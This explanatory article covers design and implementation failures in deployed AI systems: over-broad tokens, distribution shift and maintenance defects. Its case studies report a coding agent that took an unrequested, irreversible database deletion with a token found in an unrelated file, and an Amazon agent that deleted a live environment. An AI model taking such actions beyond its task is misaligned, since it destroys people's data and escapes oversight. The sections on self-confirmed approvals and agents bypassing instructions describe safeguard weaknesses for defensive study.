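# Design and implementation failures in deployed AI systems: excessive permissions, conditions outside training, and maintenance defects

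## What design and implementation failures are, and how they arise

A design and implementation failure is a malfunction caused by how people planned, built, deployed or maintained an AI system, with no attacker involved. The category is one of three that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) used in December 2023 to sort AI risks to power grids, water systems and similar services, which it helps operators protect. CISA's wording appears in *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

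"Attacks using AI" covers planning, automating or scaling up an attack with AI, for instance by generating messages that trick staff into revealing information. "Attacks targeting AI systems" covers manipulating an AI system into harmful behaviour. "Failures in AI design and implementation" are flaws in how people plan, structure, implement or run an AI system that lead to malfunctions or to unintended behaviour that harms infrastructure. Only the last word of this definition is specific to infrastructure, and the rest fits a coding tool or a hospital alarm just as well. According to *Feds*, a 2024 trade-press article in Dark Reading, the US Department of Energy made much the same distinction that year, listing "unintentional failure modes" separately from attacks on AI, hostile uses of AI and compromise of the AI supply chain.

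Whether an incident counts as an attack or a design failure depends on what triggers the harm, because the same flaw can cause damage with or without an attacker. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by the Australian Cyber Security Centre with CISA and four other agencies, gives an example of an attack. The guidance covers AI agents, which are systems in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through software tools. In the example, a company gives an agent write access to the whole file system so that it can install security patches. A malicious insider asks the agent to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs. If an honest employee had instead asked for a general clean-up and the agent had mistaken the logs for clutter, the same permission would have led to the same loss, but the event would count as a design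 failure.

### Where faults enter

An AI system passes through roughly six stages: design, training, integration, deployment, operation and update. Official lists divide the process differently. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, written for industrial operators, has four stages. Excessive permissions, unfamiliar conditions and maintenance defects tend to arise at different stages, often long before anyone notices them.

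During design, builders decide what the system is for, which data and tools it can reach, and what conditions it should work in. For an automated vehicle, these conditions, such as certain roads, speeds and weather, make up the operational design domain. Many excessive permissions date from this stage. The Australian Cyber Security Centre observes that organisations often grant access too broadly at this point and overlook the consequences.

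Training leaves gaps in what a model learns. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) illustrates them with a traffic-sign detector for European roads. A Chinese sign lies outside the vehicle's design domain, so the designers never claimed that the detector would recognise it. A rare European sign lies inside the domain, but the model may never learn it if only a few training images contain it. Even when the images cover a sign adequately, developers can pick the training settings with the best overall score and end up with a model that misses that sign. The gaps inside the domain seem more dangerous, because they affect the vehicle where its designers said it could operate safely.

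During integration, engineers connect the model to sensors, databases and other programs. Interoperability defects arise at this stage when two systems exchange data based on mismatched assumptions. Hodge and colleagues describe a module that calculates temperature in Celsius for a system designed for Fahrenheit.

Operators give an AI system working credentials when they deploy it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre describes a hypothetical company that gives a purchasing agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts "to reduce friction", and checks those permissions only once, on the day of deployment. Once the system is running, its accuracy may fall because conditions change while the model stays the same, which engineers call model drift. Updates can also introduce maintenance defects. A new model version, a revised prompt, a changed database or a patch to a neighbouring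 program can break something that used to work.

### Permissions and access tokens

Suppose an employee, Ana, asks a scheduling assistant to find her a free hour on Thursday. The assistant is a language model connected to her company's calendar service. The service receives only a request from a program and an access token, which is a string that proves its holder may perform certain actions. If the token is valid and covers the requested action, the service carries out the action without checking whether it makes sense.

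This task needs only a token that can read Ana's own calendar. The administrator may have issued one that can read, change and delete every calendar in the company, because that is quicker to set up and never produces a "permission denied" message. Suppose Ana writes "clear Thursday afternoon" and the assistant sends a request to delete the whole team's meetings. The service would refuse that request with the narrow token, but with the broad one it would delete the meetings and log a valid request from an authorised program. The broad token has a larger blast radius, meaning everything that one mistaken action can damage. It also breaks the rule of least privilege, which is that a user or program should hold only the access its task needs. The Australian Cyber Security Centre names two common breaches of this rule: a calendar bot with access to all meeting data, and an email assistant that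 can write to any inbox.

Telling the assistant never to delete anything is less reliable than limiting its token. An instruction is more text for the language model to process, and the centre warns that agents may bypass system-level instructions in pursuit of an objective. The token's limits apply whatever text the model produces, provided that the agent cannot get a broader token elsewhere.

### When the data in use differ from the training data

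Let x be an input, such as a camera image, and y the correct answer for it, such as "stop sign". P(x, y) is the probability of each pair of input and answer in the training data, and Q(x, y) is the same quantity for the data that the model meets in use. Distribution shift means that Q differs from P. To see what kind of difference it is, one splits the joint probability into two factors:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x)

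P(x) describes how often each input x occurs, and P(y | x) describes which answer y is correct for that input. Training fits the model to P(y | x), and the fit is generally best for common inputs because they make up most of the examples.

In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes (Q(x) ≠ P(x)), but the relationship between inputs and correct answers stays the same (Q(y | x) = P(y | x)). Hodge and colleagues mention a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. Suppose, for illustration, that the model errs on 2% of daytime images and 30% of night images. If 95% of the test images come from daytime, the measured error is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 30% = 3.4%. On a vehicle that drives half its hours in the dark, the same model's error is 16%, because night images make up half of its inputs instead of 5%.

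In a concept shift (also called concept drift), the distribution of inputs stays the same but the correct answers change (Q(x) = P(x), but Q(y | x) ≠ P(y | x)). *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives the example of news articles, which are local or world news depending on where the newspaper is, so the same articles need different labels in another city. According to *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of software that tracks what students have learned, this is perhaps the hardest kind of shift to adapt to, since P(y | x) is what the model estimates.

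The type of shift affects how a system can be repaired. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) explains that when traffic volumes change and a signal controller encounters unfamiliar numbers of cars in each lane, more training data can solve the problem where such data exist. After a concept shift, more data of the old kind reinforces the outdated answers, so someone has to collect new labels. Medical data often change in messier ways than either case. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) objects that existing remedies assume either a specific kind of shift or access to samples from the new setting, which does not match how medical data change.

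A model can also fail when a condition becomes more or less common, a change statisticians call label shift. For example, a symptom might occur in 90% of infected people and 10% of healthy people. In a clinic where half the patients are infected, a patient with the symptom has a 90% chance of being infected. In a clinic where only 5% are infected, the chance is 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.095), or about 32%. A model that learned its probabilities in the first clinic would still output 90% in the second, even though the disease presents the same way in both.

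A fault can fit more than one category. Hodge and colleagues classify the Celsius and Fahrenheit mix-up as covariate shift, and the numbers reaching the model do change. But the meaning of the input changes too, because a reading of 30 is hot in Celsius and below freezing in Fahrenheit.

### Why a model can be confident about an unfamiliar input

None of this would be so dangerous if models reported low confidence whenever they met something new. Often they do not, and for image classifiers the reason lies partly in arithmetic. A typical classifier computes a score s for each class it knows and converts the scores into percentages with a formula called softmax:

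confidence in class k = exp(s_k) / [exp(s_1) + … + exp(s_K)]

The percentages always add up to 100 over the known classes, and there is usually no entry for "none of these". Scores of 5, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and truck give 98% for cat, and doubling all three scores raises this to 99.96%. The formula measures how far the top score is above the others, not how closely the input resembles anything in the training data.

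*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a classifier can be almost certain of its answer on inputs far from its training data. The result applies to networks built from ReLU units, a very common component that passes positive values on unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into finitely many regions, and inside each region every score is a linear function of the input. Multiplying almost any input by larger and larger numbers eventually moves it into a region that extends to infinity, where it stays. The gap between the top score and the rest then grows in proportion to the multiplier, and the confidence approaches 100%. The proof does not apply directly to ordinary images, because pixel values have a maximum.

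Measurements on real images support the same conclusion, though. Tang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence*, trained a standard classifier on photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. Its average confidence was 98% on new photographs of those ten kinds and 84% on photographs of house numbers, for which all ten possible answers were wrong. Complete uncertainty among ten classes would be 10%. The researchers then added artificial ambiguous images to the training and taught the network to spread its confidence evenly across the ten classes for those images. Average confidence on house numbers fell to 13%, but errors on the original ten kinds rose from 5.8% to 7.5%. Confidence still averaged 65% on photographs of other everyday objects, which look more like the training images. Training can therefore reduce overconfidence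 a good deal, but it helps least when unfamiliar images resemble familiar ones.

That remainder fits a second explanation. A network compresses each input into a short list of internal values before it computes the scores. Two quite different inputs can end up with nearly the same list, and no later step can then tell them apart. *Noise reduction in BERT NER models for clinical entity extraction* (2026) cites a 2021 analysis by Pearce and colleagues that found this overlap more important than the runaway scores far from the data.

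Language models have an additional incentive problem. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that training and evaluation reward guessing over admitting uncertainty, like an exam that gives no marks for a blank. On a one-mark question, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns a tenth of a mark on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. A reader may catch a chatbot's wrong guess, but an agent can act on one, for example by deleting data, before anyone has read it.

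### Why learned systems are harder to maintain

Programmers write the rules that ordinary software follows and can find them in the code. A learned model's behaviour comes instead from millions or billions of numerical values that training adjusted to fit the data, so there is no line of code where a programmer can look up the rule. A change in the data can therefore change what the system does even if nobody has changed the program.

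The failure may also be silent. If the module in the temperature example had sent a word instead of a number, the receiving program would probably have stopped with an error. But a Celsius value in a Fahrenheit field is still a valid number, so the model returns a valid prediction and technical monitoring shows no fault. Only comparing predictions with actual outcomes will reveal the loss of quality, and in some uses the outcomes arrive months later or are never recorded. Conventional programs can also fail silently, but their maintainers can more often specify the correct output in advance and test for it.

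Repairs are less predictable because retraining adjusts many values at once. Fixing one error can introduce another where the engineers were not looking. A staged rollout, which releases a change to a small share of users first, helps only if someone measures quality for those users. Rolling back to the last working version undoes a bad update but does not fix drift, because the old version does not fit the new conditions either. Hodge and colleagues therefore treat monitoring as part of deployment, along with an update strategy that states in advance how operators should respond to an alert.

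Faults in AI agents are hard to reproduce and to trace. The Australian Cyber Security Centre notes that identical prompts can lead to different actions, because of randomness in the model or differences in context. It also notes that when several agents share a task, fragmented logs make it hard to tell which component caused an error.

### What a company's own account can establish

Tracing the causes of a failure requires a detailed record of what the system could reach or had learned, what changed, and what happened next. The cases below all have public records with this detail, but such records are scarce. According to a workshop report by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, AI has no equivalent of cybersecurity's well-established channels for sharing information about incidents, and it is unclear what counts as an AI incident and which incidents operators should report.

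The best available document is often a post-mortem, the company's own written account of an incident, its causes and its repairs. Few sources explain the mechanics of a failure better, because the company holds the logs, code and configuration. Its engineers can establish which command ran, when, and under whose token, and can often rerun the faulty step to confirm the explanation. Outsiders can check parts of the account, such as the hours of an outage. Admissions that embarrass the company deserve more trust than statements that excuse it.

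The weaknesses of a company's post-mortem are in what it emphasizes and what it omits. The company chooses what to publish with customers, regulators and possible lawsuits in mind. It can blame an employee's mistake or the access that let the mistake do so much damage, and both descriptions can be true of the same event. If it says a new safeguard would have prevented the failure, that is a prediction, which post-mortems seldom test. And if an agent took the harmful step, the company may know exactly what the agent did without knowing why. Asking the agent afterwards produces more generated text, which might not match the process that led to the action.

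Post-mortems also cannot show how common such failures are. Companies tend to write them after outages that customers noticed, so slow losses of accuracy are probably underrepresented. Official estimates do not show the frequency either. GAO found that only one of 17 federal assessments of AI risk to infrastructure gave the likelihood of the harms it listed.

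## A coding agent deletes a company's production database (PocketOS, April 2026)

On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, posted an account on X the next day, titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database, responded the following Tuesday with *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, one of its engineers.

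### The sequence of events

The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.6. According to Crane, it was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of the system where developers test changes before customers see them. It ran into a credential mismatch there, which usually means that a program's login details are not the ones a service expects. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, the disk space where Railway keeps a database's files, although nobody had asked it to delete anything.

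To do this, the agent needed an access token, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses at which customers reach a service. The agent used it to send a single request to Railway's API, the interface through which programs send Railway instructions, with the operation volumeDelete and the ID of one volume. The token was valid, so Railway's system deleted the volume, which held the production database that customers were using. The backups that PocketOS could see in its Railway account disappeared with it. Crane says this took nine seconds.

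How a staging task reached production data is still partly unexplained. The agent later wrote to Crane that it had assumed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether staging and production shared the volume's ID. A shared ID is at least possible, because Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* distinguishes a volume from a "volume instance", which is the volume as it exists in one environment. The agent's request gave a volume ID and no environment. Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab confirms that a shared ID was the cause.

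Crane publicly alerted Railway within ten minutes, and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, replied that this "1000% shouldn't be possible". On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that no longer had any record of these renters. PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy of the database, and Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild newer bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Firms that had signed up during those three months were still paying through Stripe, the payment service, but had no account in the restored database.

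Railway recovered the missing data on Sunday, as Leib (2026) reported for ABC News in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*. Crane and Cooper both said publicly that this took 30 minutes, counting from when Cooper got involved, but it took about two days from the deletion.

Press reports got two other details wrong. *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), an article in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of such cases, gives the date as "Friday, April 25", but the 25th was a Saturday. The database's own entry gives the 24th, which fits Crane's remark that Railway had advertised its agent connection the day before, on 23 April. Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026) describes an outage of more than 30 hours. But in Crane's post, 30 hours is how long he had been waiting to hear whether Railway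 could recover the data, and by then his customers were already working with the old copy.

### Written instructions

Cursor gives its agents standing rules, and Crane had added safety rules for the project. The agent afterwards quoted one of these rules, which forbids "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asks for them. Git tracks versions of code, so the rule, read literally, does not cover a request to a hosting company. Most people would apply it anyway, since losing a customer database is worse than losing some code history. But a model might not extend the rule this way, and nobody can write a list of forbidden commands that covers every case.

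Crane concludes that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing", and that enforcement has to happen in the token system and the API. This seems right, and it also applies to the scheduling assistant that holds a token for every calendar in the company.

Cursor advertises stronger controls. Crane cites its documentation on "Destructive Guardrails", which can stop commands that could damage a production environment, and on Plan Mode, which limits the agent to reading until the user approves a plan. Crane does not say whether either was switched on, or whether anyone had to approve the agent's commands. The answer affects who is to blame. If an approval step was active and the command got past it, Cursor had a software defect, but if PocketOS had let the agent run commands freely, the missing approval was a setup choice. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when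 it published *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back* (2026), and their accounts would be the most useful addition to the record.

Filtering the agent's commands would also have been harder than it sounds, because a filter that looks for well-known dangerous commands, such as those that erase files, would have let this one through. The agent used curl, a common program for sending web requests, and the word "volumeDelete" appeared only in the text that curl sent.

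### The token

Crane and Railway disagree most directly about the token. Crane writes that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning it has unrestricted administrator access. He says customers cannot limit a token by operation, environment or resource, and that he would never have stored this one had he known what it could do.

Abdelwahab replies that Railway has four levels of access. An account token gives access to everything the user owns, in every workspace the user belongs to. A workspace token gives access to one workspace, and a project token gives access to one project and can be limited to a single environment. The fourth is OAuth, through which a user approves specific permissions for an outside application. PocketOS's token was an account token, the broadest kind. Abdelwahab acknowledges that the token creation process "didn't make it obvious which one to pick" and that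 the easiest route gave more access than the work required.

Railway's documentation supports part of each account. According to Railway's *Public API*, a project token works in only one environment, so Crane was wrong to say that tokens could not be limited that way. But the three kinds of token that customers can create by hand differ only in where they work, and none is restricted to certain actions, such as reading data or editing domains. In *API Token Read Only Access*, a thread on Railway's forum, mariocodesforfun asked for a read-only token and was told that tokens inherit the user's own access. Crane thought he had a token for managing domains, but Railway apparently offered no such token except through the OAuth route meant for outside applications.

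Railway already knew that customers found token permissions confusing. Its January 2026 product announcement described users creating a token by hand and then having to "hope they didn't mess up the permissions" (Railway, 2026). Even in the December 2026 documentation, a user gets the broadest token by choosing "No workspace", a label that could easily suggest less access.

### Immediate deletion

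When a customer deleted a volume in Railway's web dashboard, Railway kept the data for 48 hours and emailed a link for restoring it, which engineers call a soft delete. A deletion through the API took effect immediately. As of ten days before the incident, Railway's API guide warned that the operation "will permanently delete the volume and all its data".

Abdelwahab explains that automated scripts rely on the API to carry out valid requests without further confirmation. That is a fair argument against a confirmation step, which would leave scripts waiting for an answer, but not against soft deletion, because a script can continue while the data sits in a queue. In a statement to ABC News quoted by Leib, Cooper said the agent had called a "legacy endpoint", an old part of the API that did not delay deletion. Yet Railway's guide presented volumeDelete as the ordinary way to delete a volume.

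Eleven days earlier, another customer had lost production data through the same operation. In *Postgress volume lost*, a post on Railway's forum, antjanlaban (2026) wrote that a database would not start because two volumes were attached at the same location. The customer tried to fix this by deleting one volume through the API, but deleted the wrong one. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent and that the API "bypasses this safeguard", meaning the 48-hour window. The post mentions no AI agent. Railway's staff therefore knew that a single mistaken request could destroy a customer's data, whoever sent it.

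The employee's reply also casts some doubt on how far customers could rely on a rescue like the one PocketOS got. Abdelwahab writes that Railway keeps "disaster backups" for all customers, even those who have not set up their own, but the employee did not mention these to antjanlaban, who had asked specifically for any copy in Railway's infrastructure.

### Backups within the blast radius

Railway lets customers schedule daily, weekly or monthly backups of a volume. Crane says that these are stored in the same volume as the data, and he cites Railway's own warning that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab says instead that deleting the volume set off a cascading delete, which removes a record along with those that depend on it, and that this made the backups "look unavailable" in the dashboard. Railway keeps separate disaster backups offsite in case of hardware failure or a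 natural disaster.

Railway restored the data, so some copy had survived. Neither Abdelwahab nor Cooper specifies whether it was a disaster backup or an ordinary backup that had only disappeared from view. If it was a disaster backup, Crane may have been right that the ordinary ones were gone. This made little difference to PocketOS that weekend, because its staff could not restore either kind without Railway's engineers.

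Customers had noticed the weakness before. In an earlier forum thread, *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*, tlonny described often wiping test volumes and worried about wiping production by mistake and losing the backups too. Another user suggested keeping a copy offsite. Railway's 2026 guide, *Back Up and Restore Postgres*, now recommends regular logical dumps, which export a database's contents to a file, and warns that only offsite dumps survive the deletion of a volume or project.

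### The agent's "confession"

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the database. The agent began its reply by repeating, in capitals, a rule against guessing. It wrote that it had broken this rule by guessing that the deletion "would be scoped to staging only", then listed the principles it had violated. Crane treats the reply as an admission by the agent, "on the record, in writing".

The reply is useful evidence of what the agent did, but it is mostly redundant because the session log would show whether anyone had asked for a deletion and whether the agent had opened Railway's documentation first. The reply is weak evidence of why the agent did it, because it is newly generated text, presumably based on the session record, the safety rules and a question from an upset user. A different model given the same material could have written much the same confession without having deleted anything.

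The sentence about guessing in the agent's apology is consistent with two explanations. The model may have wrongly represented the volume as belonging to staging. Or its processing may not have concerned the volume's contents at all, and it produced a deletion because deleting and recreating a broken component is a common fix in its training data. Clearer labels on production volumes would help with the first problem but might do little for the second.

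Better evidence of the agent's reasons would come from the text the model generated before it sent the request, and from running the same situation many times with one detail changed, such as the volume's name. Researchers have since done experiments of this kind on how agents choose their tools. Crane's post quotes the command and the later explanation, but nothing the agent wrote in between. Abdelwahab's statement that the agent "decided that deletion was a reasonable step" is also weak evidence, because Railway's records would contain the request but not the reasons for it.

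### Which change would have saved the data

The table below gives the likely result if PocketOS or Railway had made one change and left everything else the same. None of these changes depends on knowing why the agent acted.

| Single change | Would the agent have deleted the live data? | Likely loss |
|---|---|---|
| Token limited to the staging environment | Probably not | None |
| Token limited to the production environment | Yes | Same as the actual loss |
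| Token limited to editing domains | No | None |
| 48-hour soft delete in the API | Yes, but reversibly | A short outage |
| Daily backup stored elsewhere under a separate login | Yes | Up to a day of data, and the time needed to restore |
| Approval by a person on another device | Only if the person approved | None if refused |

A project token would have prevented the deletion only in some circumstances, though Abdelwahab's statement that "the right scope existed" suggests it would have been enough. Crane wanted to manage the domains of PocketOS's services, presumably including those that customers used, which would have required a token valid in production. Such a token could still have deleted the production volume, because Railway restricts where a project token works but not which actions it can take. A project token would have helped if it had covered only staging, or if Crane had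 kept the production token where the agent could not read it. If staging and production did share a volume ID, even a staging token would have been safe only if Railway's system checked every environment the deletion affected.

Soft deletion would almost certainly have saved PocketOS's data, though the company would still have gone offline. Crane noticed the loss within ten minutes and would have had nearly two days to reverse it. This looks like the most dependable of the changes, since the customer doesn't have to plan ahead and it works whether the mistake comes from an agent, a script or an engineer. It would have saved antjanlaban's data as well. It relies on somebody noticing in time, which is less likely with a rarely used archive than with a booking system. The agent must also be unable to shorten the waiting period. Railway seems to prevent this. When a customer in *Detached volume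 cannot be deleted* (2026) asked to have a volume removed sooner, automated support replied that the window "cannot be shortened".

Separate backups would have reduced the loss without preventing it. With a dump at 03:00 every day, as in Railway's example, PocketOS would have lost only the bookings made between that morning's dump and the deletion on Friday afternoon, instead of three months of them. Customers would still have been offline until someone restored the file. The backups also need separate credentials. In Railway's guide, customers create a storage bucket for the dumps inside the same project, with storage outside Railway mentioned as an alternative. An account token can presumably reach a bucket in the project, so outside storage is much safer against an agent holding such a token.

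A confirmation step could have prevented both the outage and the loss, but only if the agent could not complete it itself. Crane proposes typing the volume's name, or approval by text message or email. An agent that can send a deletion request can also type a name, and it may be able to read email. A Railway program that connects agents to its service from the user's own computer has a similar weakness. According to *Railway MCP*, a listing of Railway's agent tools, the program previews a destructive action and then requires the setting "confirm: true", which the agent can presumably supply itself. The preview might still help by showing the model that a volume belongs to production. Approval on a separate phone would be stronger, provided the message included the service and environment, because someone who saw only an ID beginning "3d2c42fb" would have had little reason to refuse.

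### Railway's repairs and what they leave open

By the Tuesday after the incident, Railway had changed the API so that volumes deleted through it stay recoverable for 48 hours. It announced the change to customers in *Changelog #0288* on 1 May. Abdelwahab adds that Railway now also delays deleting the backups. Together, these changes prevent customers from losing data in exactly the way PocketOS did.

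Wiping a Railway volume, which empties it without deleting it, still deletes all of its backups, according to Railway's *Backups* as of December 2026. In May, two weeks after the PocketOS incident, muckenhammer-create (2026), in *Production Data Loss*, asked for help on Railway's forum after accidentally replacing a production volume. The reply was that a deleted volume could be restored within 48 hours, but that there was "no path forward" for a wiped one. According to Railway's documentation, its dashboard runs on the same API that it offers to customers, so an agent with a broad token could probably send a wipe request too.

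Tokens have changed less. Abdelwahab promised to review how customers choose between them, but in December 2026 the documentation still listed three kinds of manually created token, none of which could be restricted to particular actions. In August, forum member dimau asked in *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents* for a read-only token so that an agent could not delete production data. Another member replied that none existed and recommended written instructions, much like those PocketOS had relied on, telling the agent to ask permission before doing anything destructive.

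Abdelwahab also presents Guardrails, a feature that lets administrators disable certain actions for other members of a workspace. Its two policies at the time concerned public web addresses and public network connections, not deletion. Railway's remote connection for AI agents is more relevant. It uses short-lived tokens instead of ones stored on disk, lets the user choose which projects the agent can reach, and offers a fixed set of tools. Abdelwahab overstates the protection in writing that this makes it "not possible for an agent to go rogue". According to Railway, one of the tools passes plain-language requests for more complex operations to Railway's own agent, although Abdelwahab says that agent holds destructive changes for the user to review. A coding agent that can run commands on a developer's computer also doesn't have to use the connection. If it finds an account token in a file,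 it can call the API directly, as Cursor's agent did in April.

Many of the old tokens left in such files stopped working on 21 October 2026, when Railway cancelled every user session and token after an unrelated break-in (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026, *Incident Report*). The attacker had stolen a credential meant only for building customers' software, but an internal system accepted it for other purposes and let the attacker read data from other customers' builds. Railway has since restricted what its build servers can reach. Customers who still needed tokens had to create new ones, and a new account token gives as much access as the one Crane stored.

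## An agent that inherited an engineer's access (Amazon Web Services, December 2025)

The agent that deleted PocketOS's database first had to come across a powerful token, but an agent at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division, apparently had an engineer's full access from the moment it started work. AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending on AWS, went down in one of the company's two regions in mainland China in mid-December 2025 while an engineer was using the agent.

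The Financial Times first reported the event in February 2026, citing four people familiar with it. According to The Decoder's summary of that report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes to the system. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", the setup the service ran on, and the interruption lasted 13 hours. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve the problem "without intervention", and that the result was "entirely foreseeable".

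In a post on 20 February, Amazon blamed "user error", specifically a misconfigured role, and said the same thing could happen with "any developer tool (AI powered or not) or manual action". It added that no customer had contacted the company about the interruption. AWS also called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence, according to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*.

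These accounts disagree about the cause of the interruption, but they conflict less than the headlines suggest. In its post, Amazon does not deny that Kiro deleted the environment, and it describes the length of the interruption only as "brief".

The two sides also disagree about whether a second event affected AWS. Amazon employees told the Financial Times of another outage, which involved the coding assistant Amazon Q Developer. In its post, Amazon called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

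AWS has not published its internal post-mortem on the Cost Explorer outage, so the public has no log, command or list of permissions to examine. Some of this evidence was public in the PocketOS case. The account of the mechanism below relies on what anonymous employees said, short company statements and AWS's general documentation.

### How the agent came to hold the engineer's role

In AWS, a role is a named set of permissions that a person or program takes on temporarily. The Financial Times reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave them that person's permissions. Amazon told the newspaper that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". If both are right, the engineer's role included more permissions than intended, and the agent received all of them.

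An agent can get this much access without anyone specifically deciding to grant it. A security guide that AWS published for customers in April 2026 describes how this happens with Kiro and similar agents. The agent runs on the developer's computer, where it can use the developer's AWS credentials. The developer names a profile in a settings file, and the agent's requests go out under that profile. The agent can also open a command line and run the commands the developer would run. The guide says developers often let agents use administrator credentials or even production roles.

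### Limiting what one session can do

An engineer can use a broad role and still give an agent less. AWS's *Permissions for AssumeRole, AssumeRoleWithSAML, and AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity* describes a session policy, which is a list of permissions that someone attaches when requesting temporary credentials for a role. The session can do only what the role and the policy both allow:

session access = role's permissions ∩ session policy

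The symbol ∩ means the overlap of two sets. Suppose an agent has to correct a settings file in a storage bucket called "productionapp". The table follows AWS's example, which uses the same bucket, but adds a database permission to show that a session policy cannot extend a role's permissions.

| Permission | In the engineer's role? | In the session policy? | Can the agent use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
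| s3:GetObject (read a file) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| s3:PutObject (write a file) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| s3:DeleteObject (delete a file) | Yes | No | No |
| dynamodb:PutItem (write a database record) | No | Yes | No |

AWS blocks this agent from deleting files. But the agent can still destroy a file's contents by writing a new file under the same name, unless the bucket keeps earlier versions. A tighter policy would let the agent write only to the settings file.

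As with a narrow Railway token, the limit holds only if the agent cannot reach broader credentials on the same computer. Customers also cannot add a session policy to each action taken by a ready-made assistant such as Kiro. For these assistants, AWS recommends a separate, narrower role with a permission boundary, which is the maximum set of permissions that the security team allows a role to have. As with a session policy, the agent can do only what both the role's own permissions and the boundary allow. Putting the boundary on the engineer's ordinary role would restrict the engineer as well.

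AWS has built another control that does not restrict the engineer's own access. When an agent's request comes through one of the servers that AWS runs to connect agents to its services, the server marks the request. AWS explains that a policy can then let a person delete something but refuse the same request from an agent using the same role. If the agent uses the command line instead, its request is not marked, so the policy would not block it. Removing the delete permission from the agent's role is safer because it blocks both routes.

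### The second approval

Many companies require two people for a change to production. An engineer proposes the change, a colleague reviews it, and the deployment system blocks it until the colleague approves. The colleague may notice something the engineer overlooked, for instance that customers are still using the affected environment.

The Financial Times reported that the engineers in both incidents did not need a second approval, which AWS would normally have required. The Verge's explanation, excerpted in Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake*, is that Kiro's changes normally need sign-off from two people, but Kiro had its operator's permissions, which were broader than expected. Probably the approval step applied to the usual route for changes, while the engineer's role could alter production directly, but Amazon has not confirmed this.

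AWS told CRN that Kiro by default "requests authorization before taking any action", and that users configure which actions it can take. Amazon has not said whether the engineer had changed this default. "User error" is a good description if the engineer saw a request to delete the environment and approved it. But the senior employee's remark suggests that the engineer had let Kiro work unattended, in which case no person considered the deletion. Even under the default setting, only the operator has to approve an action, and the operator may misunderstand the situation in the same way as the agent.

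After the incident, AWS introduced staff training and "mandatory peer review for production access". This could mean that a colleague approves the engineer's access to a production system, in which case an agent could still choose a destructive repair once access is granted. Reviewing each destructive command would give more protection.

This repair also requires the colleague to read what they approve. An unnamed Amazon engineer quoted in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database* (Nolan, 2026) said that people have become so reliant on AI that "they stop reviewing the code altogether". One engineer's remark is weak evidence about Amazon as a whole, but skipped review is the most likely way for this repair to fail.

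### Was it "user error, not AI"?

Amazon is almost certainly right that the role would also have let a person or a script delete the environment, because AWS checks whether an action is permitted, regardless of the reason for it. But this does not mean that a person or a script would have deleted it.

An engineer who knew that customers were using Cost Explorer would probably have tried a smaller repair first, but rebuilding an environment from scratch is ordinary practice in cloud computing, and an engineer who mistook this one for a test copy might have deleted it. If a person would have made the same choice, the right fix is a narrower role and a second approval for everyone, because rules aimed only at agents would not prevent a person from causing a similar accident. If a person would have refrained, the engineer's judgement had been making up for the excessive role, and giving that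 role to an agent removed the protection, so agents would need tighter limits than engineers.

AWS's own April guide for customers supports tighter limits on agents. It says that developers' broad permissions rely on human judgement as a safeguard, which is missing when an agent acts with the same permissions, and it recommends different rules for agents and people. The guide does not discuss the December outage, but its advice is hard to reconcile with calling the agent's involvement a coincidence.

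A fixed script would have deleted the environment only if someone had written that step into it. A reviewer could have read the step beforehand, and a trial run would probably have exposed it. An agent chooses its steps as it works, so approving the task in advance does not mean approving the deletion. Scripts do sometimes delete the wrong thing, usually because a setting points to the wrong place, and engineers can then correct the setting and test the script. AWS's cost tools have also failed after an ordinary change. In July 2026, some customers saw billing estimates in the quadrillions of dollars, which AWS traced to a configuration change that stopped updates to its unit-conversion data, The Stack reported.

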